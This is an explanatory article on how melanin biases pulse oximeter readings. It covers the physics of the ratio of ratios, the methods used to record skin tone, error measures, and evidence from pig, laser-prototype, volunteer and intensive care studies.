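# Skin Tone Bias in Optical Health Measurements and Its Lessons for Validating Medical AI

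## How light reads the body and how skin tone is measured

A pulse oximeter, usually a small clip on the fingertip, estimates the oxygen in a person's blood by shining light through the skin. Its reading, called SpO2, is an estimate of SaO2, the share of hemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen, which a laboratory measures from a blood sample. The two numbers can differ enough that hypoxemia, or abnormally low oxygen in the blood, goes unnoticed. For example, a hospital patient with an SaO2 of 87%, low enough to count as hypoxemia, might have an SpO2 of 93%, which would not cause concern on its own.

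The patient is hypothetical, but the size of the gap comes from a study of COVID-19 patients by Crooks and colleagues, cited in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*. When SaO2 was between 85% and 89%, oximeters read too high by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in White patients. Adding those averages to the patient's SaO2 of 87% gives readings of about 93%, 91% and 89%. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* defines occult hypoxemia as an SaO2 below 88% with an SpO2 of 92% or more, so the 93% reading qualifies. The 91% reading is four points too high but does not qualify. It is therefore worth checking the cutoffs in any such study before interpreting its percentages.

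Crooks and colleagues sorted their patients by ethnic group rather than skin tone. Whether the gap they found amounts to skin tone bias, a systematic difference in a product's performance between people with darker and lighter skin, depends on how closely ethnic group corresponds to skin tone. Judging this requires some knowledge of how the device produces its reading and how skin tone is measured.

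### From light to a percentage

Hemoglobin changes color as it takes up oxygen. A pulse oximeter detects this change by shining two small lamps through a finger, one red, typically at a wavelength of 660 nanometers, and one infrared, typically at 940. Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more infrared light and less red light than hemoglobin without oxygen, according to *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), a paper that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wrote for a panel of outside advisers. A detector on the far side of the finger records how much of each color arrives. The less oxygen the blood carries, the more the red beam dims relative to the infrared one.

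But a finger also contains skin, bone and venous blood, which absorb light in amounts that are unknown for any given finger. The pulse makes it possible to separate the arterial blood's absorption from the rest. At each heartbeat the arteries swell slightly, the extra blood absorbs more light, and the detector's signal dips. The signal therefore has a large steady part, which engineers label DC, and a small ripple on top of it, which they label AC. Only the arterial blood produces the ripple. *Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation Measured by Pulse Oximetry in Hypoxemia. Part 1* points out that nail polish, for example, absorbs the same amount during a beat as between beats, so its effect cancels out.

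The device divides the ripple by the steady part at each wavelength, then divides the red result by the infrared one. *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* gives this "ratio of ratios" as

R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

Suppose the steady red signal is 1,000 units with a ripple of 10, and the steady infrared signal is 1,000 units with a ripple of 20. The two fractions are 1% and 2%, so R is 0.5. If a film over the finger absorbs half of the red light, the steady red signal falls to 500 and the ripple to 5, so the fraction is still 1% and R is still 0.5. In theory, the division therefore cancels the effect of skin color, just as it cancels the effect of the lamp's brightness. But the FDA concluded that the ratio appears insufficient to account for the effects of skin pigmentation, and melanin, the skin's main pigment, can still distort the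 reading.

A pulse oximeter has to convert R into an oxygen saturation. The Beer–Lambert law, which relates the absorption of light to the concentration of the absorbing substance, would give the conversion if light went straight through a finger, but tissue scatters light, and scatters red and infrared differently. Manufacturers therefore find the conversion by experiment. They lower the oxygen saturation of healthy volunteers in stages, record R and measure SaO2 in arterial blood at each stage, and fit a curve to the results. The device then uses this curve to convert R into the percentage it displays.

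According to *How Should Oxygen Supplementation Be Guided by Pulse Oximetry in Children*, an R of 0.5 typically corresponds to a reading of about 100%, and an R of 1.0 to about 82%. If the curve is roughly straight between those points, a change of 0.1 in R moves the reading by 3.6 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between Asian and White patients in the figures from Crooks and colleagues. Anything that shifted R by 0.1 in one group of people but not another would therefore produce a gap of about that size.

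The curve is also somewhat suspect because each manufacturer fits its own to its own volunteers, then applies it to everybody. *Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Finger Choice on Accuracy of Oxygen Saturation* describes the usual volunteers as healthy non-smokers. The curves are trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check whose measurements they are based on. *The Effect of Optical Crosstalk on Accuracy of Reflectance-Type Pulse Oximeter* does describe one, for a mobile health care sensor. The sensor's developers fitted the equation SpO2 = α + βR + γR² to measurements from ten volunteers, three of them African Americans with dark skin. They took their reference values from another company's pulse oximeter instead of from blood, so the new curve included any error in that oximeter.

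Even a well-calibrated oximeter's reading represents a range of possible true values. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, includes sample label wording in which a reading of 90% may mean a true value from 87% to 93%, and a reading of 80% may mean 75% to 85%. That uncertainty applies to everyone. Skin tone bias is a separate problem, in which one group's readings tend to be higher relative to the true values than another's, whether or not they fall within that range.

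### Wrists and photographs

A smartwatch's lamps and detector sit side by side against the skin because the watch cannot shine light through the wrist to a detector on the other side. The detector catches light that has entered the wrist, scattered and come back out, and this light still ripples with each heartbeat. To count heartbeats, the watch needs only the timing of the ripple, but to estimate oxygen it needs the ripple's size at two wavelengths, which is much easier to distort. The ratio and calibration curve work as they do in a finger clip, but the sensor needs its own curve. Charlton, Allen and colleagues (2023) note in *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap*, a survey by several dozen specialists, that the wrist is not an ideal site for many uses and that movement easily corrupts the signal.

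Software that diagnoses from a photograph uses none of this physics. It works on a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Developers feed many photographs with known diagnoses to a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. They compare its output with the known diagnoses and repeatedly adjust the weights to shrink the error. The trained network then does the same arithmetic on a new photograph and produces a score for each condition, perhaps 0.7 for melanoma. No step divides out skin color, so the color of the skin around a mole remains part of the input. How well the program handles it depends largely on the photographs its developers chose, much as the oximeter's curve depends on its volunteers. For this reason, *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions* treats a range of skin types in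 the training images as essential to accuracy.

### When a reading counts as wrong

To tell whether a reading is wrong, researchers compare it with a reference standard, the best available measure of the truth. For SpO2 the reference standard is an arterial blood sample, and for a suspected skin cancer it is a biopsy.

Most uses of a test also require a yes-or-no answer, which a decision threshold provides. A nurse may call a doctor when SpO2 falls below 92%, and an app may advise a visit to a dermatologist when its melanoma score exceeds 0.5. In an imaginary group of 1,000 patients, 100 have an SaO2 below 88%. An oximeter with a threshold of 92% flags 80 of these 100 patients and 90 of the other 900. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 80%. Its false negative rate, the share of people with the condition whom it misses, is 20%. Its specificity, the share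 of people without the condition whom it does not flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90%.

If the threshold were raised to 94%, the same oximeter might catch 92 of the 100 while flagging 250 of the 900. Sensitivity would rise to 92% and specificity would fall to 72%. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the matching specificity and threshold, and readers can't tell from either figure for a whole population how the test performed in any one group within it.

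To get separate figures for people with darker and lighter skin, researchers must also record each person's skin tone. No gold standard exists for measuring skin tone, according to *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of oximeters that the English health service gave to patients for use at home.

### Four ways to record skin tone

Most variation in skin color comes from melanin in the epidermis, an outer layer 50 to 150 micrometers thick. Blood in the dermis beneath it also adds color. Melanin content changes with sun exposure, so dermatologists distinguish a person's pigmentation without exposure from the pigmentation added by the sun. Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024) describe this background in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, a review by FDA scientists. For measurement, skin tone therefore means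 the color of a specified patch of skin on a specified day. Studies have recorded it in four main ways, only one of which uses an instrument.

The fullest comparison is *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts* (2026). Lipnick, Chen and colleagues applied several methods to the same 789 adults in San Francisco, 637 of them intensive care patients and the rest healthy volunteers in a laboratory.

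Race or ethnicity is the easiest record to obtain because hospitals already hold it, and researchers who work from old records often have nothing else. It captures how people identify themselves or how someone else classified them. It correlates with pigment on average. Vasudevan and colleagues estimate that Black skin has roughly three to six times as much melanin as white skin. But it is a poor guide to any one person's pigment, as the measurements below show.

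In 1975, the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick developed his skin types to choose the first dose of ultraviolet light for white patients being treated for psoriasis. He classified patients by how their skin burned and tanned, with type I always burning and never tanning. Dermatologists later added types V and VI for brown and black skin. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* points out that types I to IV are based on the skin's response to sunlight, while types V and VI are based on its color or on ethnic origin, so the scale mixes different criteria.

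Many studies assign Fitzpatrick type without asking about sunburn. Instead, an observer looks at a person's face and picks the nearest of six color swatches. Researchers call the result perceived Fitzpatrick type. There is no standard set of swatches, and Vasudevan and colleagues report that physicians tend to place non-white people in types IV to VI based on their ethnicity.

The Monk Skin Tone scale was designed to describe skin color. Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, developed its ten shades with Google, and each shade has published color values, so a good printer can reproduce it. Of the three color charts that Lipnick and colleagues tried, the Monk scale covered the widest range from light to dark. A person still has to match skin to a shade by eye, and ten shades are few for skin tone, which varies continuously.

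Individual typology angle, or ITA, comes from an instrument that shines light on the skin and analyzes what returns. The instrument reports color in a system with three coordinates: L* for lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white; a* for red against green; and b* for yellow against blue. ITA uses two of them:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

On a graph with b* on the horizontal axis and L* on the vertical axis, ITA is the angle above or below horizontal of a line from the point (0, 50) to the skin's color. Skin with an L* of 50 has an ITA of 0°, lighter skin has a positive angle, and darker skin has a negative one. The FDA's draft lists color values for the Monk shades that can be used to practice the calculation.

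| Monk shade | L* | b* | (L* − 50) / b* | ITA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77.9 | 23.1 | 1.208 | about 50° |
| 6 | 55.1 | 26.7 | 0.191 | about 11° |
| 8 | 30.7 | 13.3 | −1.451 | about −55° |

Under the categories in common use, ITA above 55° is very light, 41° to 55° light, 28° to 41° intermediate, 10° to 28° tan, −30° to 10° brown, and anything below −30° dark. Shade 5 is therefore light, shade 6 is only just tan, and shade 8 is well into dark. The step from shade 5 to shade 6 covers about 40°.

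At the ends of the chart, b* is small, so the fraction becomes very large and the angle approaches 90° or −90°. Shade 1, which is nearly white, has an ITA of 83°, and shade 10 has an ITA of −84°. The people Lipnick and colleagues measured ranged only from 62° to −76°, and only shades 5 to 8 fall within that range. Observers still used the other shades, and the people they placed at shade 1 had a median ITA of 50°, the same as shade 5. Lighting and printing may explain part of this mismatch, and observers also seem to spread people out along the chart from lightest to darkest more than they match colors.

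ITA has weaknesses too. It ignores a*, so two patches of skin can have the same angle but differ in redness. The instruments cost about $1,500 to $10,000, need a trained operator, and can't measure skin in existing photographs, so observers' ratings are the practical option for many image collections. The category limits come from measurements on the untanned backs of mostly light-skinned volunteers, so five categories cover everything above −30° and only one covers everything below it. In the San Francisco group, nearly half of the people in that category had an ITA below −50°. Lipnick and colleagues propose splitting it at −50° and calling the lower part "very dark", and also splitting the brown category at −10°.

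How much the choice of method matters shows best when one asks what share of the same San Francisco group had dark skin.

| Definition of "dark" | Share of the group |
| --- | --- |
| Perceived Fitzpatrick type V or VI | 26% |
| Self-identified Black or African American | 23% |
| Perceived Fitzpatrick type VI only | 16% |
| Monk shades 8 to 10 | 16% |
| ITA below −30° at the forehead | 14% |
| ITA below −50° at the forehead | 7% |

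A manufacturer that tested its device on this group could truthfully report either that a quarter of the participants had dark skin or that 7% did.

### Hard cases

Lipnick and colleagues found that the inner upper arm was on average about 17° lighter than the forehead. With that difference, a person with a forehead ITA of −35° would have an arm near −18°. The forehead would be classed as dark and the arm as brown, and both readings would be correct. The back of the fingertip, above the nail, was close in tone to the forehead, and 16% of people measured below −30° there, compared with 0.7% on the palm side of the same fingertips. Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024), in *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, found a similar order among 34 healthy volunteers, with a median ITA of 19.5° at the forehead, 23.4° at the back of the fingertip and 32.2° at the inner upper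 arm.

The right place to measure skin tone depends on what the measurement is for. An oximeter's errors depend on the pigment its light passes through, so a forehead measurement helps explain them only as far as it tracks pigment in the finger. The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to measure ITA at the skin that touches the light source as well as at the forehead. For fingertip sensors, it specifies the back of the finger just behind the nail, where people vary most. The English study of home oximeters used the back of the hand because it is close to the fingertip, but notes that the most relevant site still needs to be determined. For an app that examines a mole on the shin, the relevant site is presumably the shin. An ITA value is therefore incomplete without the body site where it was measured.

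In San Francisco, the ITA of participants who described themselves as Black or African American ranged from −76° to 39°, a span of 115°. The lightest of them was lighter than the typical White participant, whose ITA was 36°. The darkest White participant, at −32°, had almost the same ITA as the median Black participant. Asian participants ranged from −54° to 47°.

This matters for the figures from Crooks and colleagues. Sorting by race puts some light-skinned people in the "dark" group and some dark-skinned people in the "light" one. If pigment causes the errors, the measured gap will usually be smaller than the gap between people with truly dark and truly light skin. But race can also be associated with other things that affect a reading, such as which hospital treated a patient and so which brand of oximeter was used. A gap between races is therefore good evidence that a device works worse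 for some patients, but weaker evidence about why. The FDA wants manufacturers to record both race and skin tone, and the agency warns in its draft against using the Monk scale as a proxy for racial and ethnic diversity.

When a study selects dark-skinned volunteers by eye, it can fill those places with people of medium skin tone without the researchers noticing. Among the San Francisco participants, only 51% of those whom observers placed in perceived Fitzpatrick types V and VI had an ITA below −30°, compared with 77% of those placed in Monk shades 8 to 10. In a small study, Leeb and colleagues also found that observers often classified people as darkly pigmented when instrument readings did not support this. They recommend that oximeter studies stop using perceived Fitzpatrick type.

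Observers do not always err in that direction, though. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured the foreheads of 52 people in Canada with two instruments and also had people judge them by eye. The judgments by eye tended to be lighter than the instrument readings, partly because one instrument, the Nix Spectro 2, gave ITA values about 36° lower on average than the other, the Delfin SkinColorCatch. One participant who reported very light skin, Fitzpatrick type I, had a Nix reading of −32°, which is classified as dark. Nine people had readings below −50° on the Nix, compared with two on the Delfin. The Nix is more likely to be the outlier, because Lipnick and colleagues found that the Delfin agreed well with a laboratory-grade instrument. Even compared with the Delfin readings, the color swatches that participants and experimenters chose together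 were about 11° too light on average.

Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, found a third pattern. Three raters scored facial photographs of 90 patients in a veterans' hospital on both the Fitzpatrick and the Monk scale, and the patients rated themselves. The raters gave darker scores to people who considered themselves light and lighter scores to people who considered themselves dark. The study did not measure skin tone with an instrument, and the patients had no mirror, so it cannot show who was right. Each rater was consistent from one viewing to the next, and the three largely agreed on the order of the patients from lightest to darkest (0.90 for Fitzpatrick and 0.85 for Monk, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed far less on the actual scores, with one pair of raters reaching only 0.29 on the Fitzpatrick scale.

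The methods rank skin tones similarly but give different values. In the Canadian study too, the methods correlated strongly while their values lay far apart. A decent ranking may be enough to test whether errors grow as skin gets darker. But a rule that some number of participants must have dark skin depends on accurate values, and a correction factor will not fix observers' ratings, because the studies found errors in different directions.

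Rating skin tone by eye as well as by instrument can expose measurement errors, as Lipnick and colleagues discovered by accident. Partway through their study, some returning volunteers, mostly with darker skin, had very different ITA values from one visit to the next, though their Monk ratings had not changed. The team found that a switch on the instrument had been set for the wrong size of opening. They discarded the affected readings and called the volunteers back.

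## How melanin shifts optical readings

Once researchers know each person's skin tone, they measure how far the oximeter's readings were from the true values. They use three measures, which are easy to confuse, and an oximeter can do well on one but badly on another.

### Mean error, scatter and A_RMS

The error of a single reading is SpO2 minus SaO2, so it is positive when the device reads too high. For n readings with errors e₁ to eₙ:

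Mean error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Scatter = √[((e₁ − mean error)² + … + (eₙ − mean error)²) / n]

A_RMS = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n] = √(mean error² + scatter²)

Mean error is the average offset, and scatter is the standard deviation of the errors, or how widely they spread around that offset. A_RMS, the root mean square error, combines the two. Medical papers usually call mean error "bias" and scatter "precision", which is awkward because a larger "precision" means a less precise device.

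Recalibration can remove an offset, but it can't reduce scatter. If four readings have errors of +1, +3, −1 and +1 points, the mean error is 1, the scatter is 1.4 and A_RMS is 1.7. If the manufacturer lowered every reading by one point, the mean error would fall to 0 and A_RMS to 1.4, but the scatter would stay at 1.4.

Skin tone bias shows up mainly as a difference in mean error between groups, and A_RMS, which combines mean error and scatter, is a poor tool for finding it. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, use pooled hospital figures from a meta-analysis by Parr and colleagues. Mean error was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, and scatter was 4.48 and 3.80. These figures give an A_RMS of 4.6 for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients. Removing the whole mean error for Black patients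 would lower their A_RMS only from 4.6 to 4.5, because nearly all of it is scatter.

### Why melanin should cancel out, and why it does not

Melanin in the epidermis does not pulse, so the division that produces R, the ratio of ratios, would cancel out its effect if each lamp emitted a single wavelength or if melanin absorbed all of a lamp's wavelengths equally.

Oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which emit a band of wavelengths around a peak. In *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, Blaney and Fantini (2026) put the width of this band at roughly 20 to 50 nanometers, measured between the points where the output falls to half its peak. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more than the longer ones, so the red light that gets through dark skin is slightly redder, on average, than the light the LED emitted.

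The shift matters because the absorption of hemoglobin without oxygen drops steeply as wavelength increases around 660 nanometers, so each pulse of blood absorbs a smaller fraction of the redder light. The pulsing part of the red signal shrinks relative to the steady part, R falls, and the device converts the lower R into a higher SpO2.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the red LED emits just two wavelengths, 100 units of each, and the patient's oxygen is low. Each pulse absorbs 2.2% of the shorter wavelength and 1.8% of the longer one. Without melanin, the ripple is 2.2 + 1.8 = 4.0 units out of 200, or 2.0%. If melanin passes 40 units of the shorter wavelength and 60 of the longer, the ripple is 0.88 + 1.08 = 1.96 units out of 100, or 1.96%. If the infrared fraction is 2.0% in both cases, R falls from 1.00 to 0.98. On the typical calibration curve, where a change of 0.1 in R moves the reading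 by about 3.6 points, that raises SpO2 by about 0.7 points. R changes because melanin absorbs the two wavelengths unequally. A layer that passed 50 units of each would absorb the same total amount of light but leave R at 1.00.

The infrared lamp causes much less error. Melanin absorbs less than a third as strongly at 940 nanometers as at 660, according to the formula Blaney and Fantini use. Hemoglobin's absorption is also fairly flat near 940 nanometers, so a small shift in wavelength has little effect.

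The same reasoning explains why the error grows as oxygen falls. Oxygenated hemoglobin absorbs little red light, and the amount hardly changes near 660 nanometers, so the shift in wavelength makes little difference in a well-oxygenated patient. As more hemoglobin loses its oxygen, more of the red ripple comes from deoxygenated hemoglobin, whose absorption is sensitive to the shift.

A calibration curve could correct for all this if everybody had the same amount of melanin. Manufacturers calibrate mostly on lighter-skinned volunteers, so the curve fits them better. Benner and colleagues point out that a curve fitted mainly to dark-skinned volunteers would read too low on light-skinned people and cause false alarms. On their account, changing the mix of volunteers only changes who gets the inaccurate readings.

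Blaney and Fantini tested the explanation in a simulation. They modeled a finger as a slab of tissue with a melanin filter on each face and computed the light reaching a detector at the high and low points of a pulse. With single-wavelength lamps, the calibration curve was identical for every amount of melanin. With LEDs that had a bandwidth of 50 nanometers, the curve changed with melanin. The error grew with more melanin, lower SaO2 and a wider band. Correcting the hemoglobin values for the shifted light more than halved the error but did not remove it, and the correction requires knowing how much melanin each patient has. They chose 50 nanometers, the upper end of the expected range, partly to make the effect easy to see, so the simulated errors are probably larger than most real devices would show.

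Blaney and Fantini describe an earlier simulation by Al-Halawani and colleagues in which the calibration curve depended on skin tone even though the model ignored the width of the band. They suspect that choices in that model, such as counting venous blood as part of the pulse, explain the difference, but they accept that two separate effects could add up. So a broad band is enough to produce skin tone bias in a model, but other effects may also contribute to the bias in real fingers.

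### A pig with two skin colors

Patients with dark and light skin can also differ in age, illness and treatment. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, avoided this problem by using Hampshire pigs, which have patches of dark and pale skin side by side. They attached a sensor to each kind of skin, so both sensors measured the same animal's blood at the same time. They then lowered the oxygen in the gas the pig breathed until its blood oxygen saturation fell from 100% to about 70%, and drew about ten arterial samples during each run.

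R rises as oxygen falls, but it rose less on the dark skin. The researchers traced the difference to the red signal, whose ripple, as a fraction of the steady signal, responded less to falling oxygen on dark skin. The infrared fraction behaved almost the same on both kinds of skin. An oximeter with a single calibration curve would convert the smaller rise in R into a smaller fall in SpO2, so its readings on dark skin would be too high, and the error would grow as oxygen fell. The broad-band explanation predicts this pattern.

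The experiment was small, with two pigs and 16 recordings, four of which the team discarded because the sensors had stuck poorly. That left six pairs of dark and pale patches, which are weaker evidence than six separate animals would be. The sensors measured reflected light, as a watch does, and might not behave like a finger clip. The lamps were equally bright on both kinds of skin, so a weaker signal on dark skin may account for some of the difference. The team also could not rule out differences in blood vessels between patches. The experiment shows that the red signal is the weak point, but because every sensor used LEDs, it does not show that the width of the LED's band is the reason.

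### Replacing the LEDs with lasers

A more direct test of the broad-band explanation is to replace the LEDs with a laser. A laser's light is nearly a single wavelength, so melanin can dim it but hardly shift its average wavelength. In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) compared a prototype laser oximeter with commercial LED models.

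The first experiment was a laboratory bench test in which a pump pushed human blood through artificial fingers at eight oxygen levels. A glass slide painted with nail polish stood in for melanin. The polish absorbs short red wavelengths more than long ones, and it moved the center of the LED's red light by about 7 nanometers. With the painted slide in the beam, the LED oximeter read higher than with a clear slide, and the difference grew as oxygen fell. The laser oximeter's readings did not change. Because the blood and the artificial finger stayed the same, the test isolates the effect of a colored filter better than a comparison between people could.

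The next test included 18 healthy volunteers, nine with skin in the three lightest shades of the Monk scale and nine in the three darkest. They breathed air with less and less oxygen while wearing two LED oximeters, from Masimo and Medtronic, and four laser prototypes. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Oximeter | Mean error, dark skin | Mean error, light skin | Difference | A_RMS, dark skin | A_RMS, light skin |
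| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | 3.07 | 2.27 | 0.80 | 4.10 | 3.42 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | 3.25 | 1.03 | 2.22 | 3.96 | 2.33 |
| Laser prototypes | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 1.67 | 2.08 |

The two LED models had almost the same mean error on dark skin, but the difference between dark-skin and light-skin error was nearly three times as large for the Medtronic model. The Masimo model also read more than two points high on light skin, so most of its error on dark skin was not due to pigment. A buyer would need both figures to compare the devices, because the dark-skin error alone makes them look equivalent and the difference alone makes the Masimo model look much better.

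The laser prototypes' mean errors were near zero in both groups. Their A_RMS was slightly worse on light skin, which may be chance.

The study was small, with nine people in each group, and the researchers chose them by matching their skin to a chart by eye. The analysis included only moments when the laser device detected a reasonably strong pulse, so it provides little evidence about patients with poor circulation. Four of the five authors worked for Zynex Monitoring Solutions, which owns the prototype. The bench test makes the result more believable, but an independent group still needs to repeat the human study.

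Benner and colleagues tried to estimate what an oximeter unaffected by melanin would achieve. They plotted the pooled errors of Black and White patients against typical melanin levels for African and European skin, drew a straight line through the two points, and extended it to zero melanin, which gave a mean error of −0.27 points and a scatter of 3.1. This method cannot test whether the relationship is straight, because a line can be drawn through any two points. It also assumes that melanin caused the entire difference between the two groups of patients. Even on this optimistic estimate, most of the scatter would remain, so lasers would not make oximeters exact.

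### What studies of people found

According to Pologe and colleagues, researchers have suspected since at least 1987 that pigment affects optical readings. *Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991) describes an early test in which 33 young Black men cycled while breathing gas mixtures that simulated high altitude. The test included no lighter-skinned volunteers, so it could measure a device's error in Black men but not whether that error differed from the error in people with lighter skin.

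In 2005, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus published *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, a laboratory comparison of three oximeter models on 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin, at saturations from 60% to 100%. The oximeters overestimated saturation more on dark skin, and the difference grew as saturation fell, according to a statement on skin tone from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007) covered 36 volunteers and two kinds of sensor, clips and adhesive probes. The pattern that the physics predicts was therefore published well before the COVID-19 pandemic. Putcha and colleagues report that Martin's *A systematic review of the effect of skin tone* later found the same dependence on saturation across 44 studies.

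Leeb and colleagues tested 11 fingertip devices on healthy volunteers at lowered oxygen levels. Most of the devices cost less than $60, and their accuracy varied by model. Five of the 11 had an A_RMS above the FDA's limit of 3%, including two of the four models that the FDA had cleared for sale. The best device, from Nonin, had an A_RMS of 2.0%, and the worst, from Biolight, had an A_RMS of 4.5%. These figures cover everyone in the study, so they don't show whether accuracy differed by skin tone.

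The researchers split the volunteers into thirds by skin tone, measured as the ITA of the back of the fingertip. Ten of the 11 devices had a higher A_RMS in the darkest third than in the lightest, according to the paper's results section, though its abstract gives nine. Seven of the 11 read higher, relative to the true value, on darker skin. The other four did not, so "pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen in dark skin" is too strong as a statement about every product.

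Even good devices showed the effect at low oxygen. When SaO2 was between 70% and 80%, Masimo's MightySat, one of the two most accurate models, had a mean error of 0.3 points in the lightest third and 4.0 in the darkest. Between 90% and 100%, the figures were −0.1 and 1.6. A cheap Contec model read low in both groups at both oxygen levels. At the lower level, it was low by 4.0 points in the lightest third and 3.4 in the darkest. The groups were tiny, and the MightySat's 4.0 comes from only 16 readings. The darkest third also included volunteers whose skin was brown rather than dark. The researchers say they had too few people to assess the effect of pigment fully.

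### Intensive care patients

Healthy volunteers sit still and have good circulation, but the EquiOx study tested an oximeter on seriously ill patients in the intensive care unit of Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital between 2022 and 2024. The team compared 1,760 readings from 631 patients with arterial blood samples taken at the same moment, and measured skin color with an instrument.

The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* reports a median error of −1.7 points, and the median reading was too low in every skin tone category. Readings were less low for patients with dark skin, at 0.5 points higher than on light skin after adjustment for other factors. About 20% of all readings were too high, and that share was larger among patients with dark skin.

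In the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* report, Carolyn Hendrickson, the study's first author, said that the devices did not perform the same across skin tones and that errors in the worrying direction were more common in patients with dark skin. The typical error was also closer to zero in these patients, which by itself looks like better performance. A device that reads low gives false alarms but rarely hides a problem, so shifting its readings up by the same amount for one group leads to fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Whether a half-point shift matters clinically depends on how many patients are near a decision threshold.

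The A_RMS was 3.9%, above the FDA's limit. The middle half of the errors lay between −2.8 and −0.5 points. If the errors had followed a bell curve, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points and an A_RMS of about 2.4%. The actual A_RMS was much larger, so a minority of readings must have been very wrong. For an individual patient, the risk of getting one of those readings may matter more than the half-point average gap.

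EquiOx is limited because only 14% of its patients had dark skin. According to ZME Science, all the oximeters also came from one manufacturer, and most patients had good oxygen levels, where the physics predicts the smallest effect. Falsely high readings were also more common in patients with diabetes, vascular disease, low body temperature or weak blood flow, so pigment was one influence among several.

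The English study of home oximeters found a similar mixture of errors. Five models read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, and they read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin at all saturations. The first error affects everyone, and the skin tone gap adds to it.

### Studies that found no effect

Some careful studies have not found the gap. Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, tested three oximeters on 100 patients in Brazil and measured ITA on the hand and fingertip. All three oximeters read high by 0.6 to 1.5 points on average, but the error had no detectable association with skin tone. Age was a better predictor. Readings were 0.05 to 0.06 points higher for each additional year of age, so a 70-year-old's reading would be about 2 points higher than a 30-year-old's at the same SaO2.

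Finding no detectable association doesn't show that there is none, though. For two of the devices, the best estimate was that readings were about 2 points higher on darker skin across a 100° range of ITA on the back of the hand. The uncertainty ranged from nearly 5 points higher to almost 1 point lower, which includes both the 0.5-point gap in EquiOx and no gap at all. When the researchers used ITA from the palm side of the fingertip, the estimates went in the opposite direction. Only ten of the 100 patients had an ITA below −30°, and all had saturations of 85% or more. With so few dark-skinned patients and so much scatter, the study could have missed an effect of the size that larger studies report.

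Barros and colleagues fairly object that pooling records from many hospitals may mix the effects of skin tone with those of quality of care. If poorer hospitals have sicker patients, and Black patients more often go to them, the worse readings at those hospitals could look like racial bias. This objection applies to the pooled figures that Benner and colleagues used, but much less to the laboratory studies and not at all to the evidence from pigs.

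Earlier studies also disagree. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* mentions two of the largest earlier clinical studies. One, of 394 intensive care patients, found larger errors in darker skin, while the other, of 400 hospital patients, found no effect. Researchers in both studies judged skin tone by eye. Shryock (2025), in *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones*, reports an analysis of 50 intensive care patients in which Masimo's oximeters were accurate in every skin tone group. Masimo announced the finding itself, and 50 patients are too few to rule out a small difference between groups.

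### Dim light and weak pulses

Melanin also absorbs light, so less reaches the detector. In theory the ratio of ratios cancels this dimming, but less light means a smaller ripple, which is harder to distinguish from the electrical noise present in every detector.

Poor blood flow (low perfusion) also shrinks the ripple. Cold hands, low blood pressure and some drugs can all cause it. Bickler and Tremper (2022) note that absorption by melanin compounds the loss of signal in these conditions. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) measured perfusion and skin tone together. According to a summary by Pologe and colleagues, the study included 146 healthy volunteers, and low perfusion appeared to worsen the overestimation on dark skin. Studies of healthy people with warm hands will therefore tend to understate the gap between dark and light skin in sick patients.

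A device's accuracy with a weak signal depends on its design. King, Dove and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems*, fed Nellcor and Masimo oximeters artificial signals that imitated newborns with thick or dark skin and weak pulses. When no more than 1% of the light got through, the average absolute error was 0.17 points for the Nellcor system and 2.79 for the Masimo system. With more light, the two performed similarly. A simulator cannot reproduce real skin, and Medtronic, which makes Nellcor oximeters, employed some of the researchers. In all three studies described here that had ties to a manufacturer, that manufacturer's product did well.

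Blaney and Fantini recommend lasers as a remedy but warn that lasers would remove only the shift in wavelength. Dark skin would still weaken the beam, so the weak-signal problem could persist.

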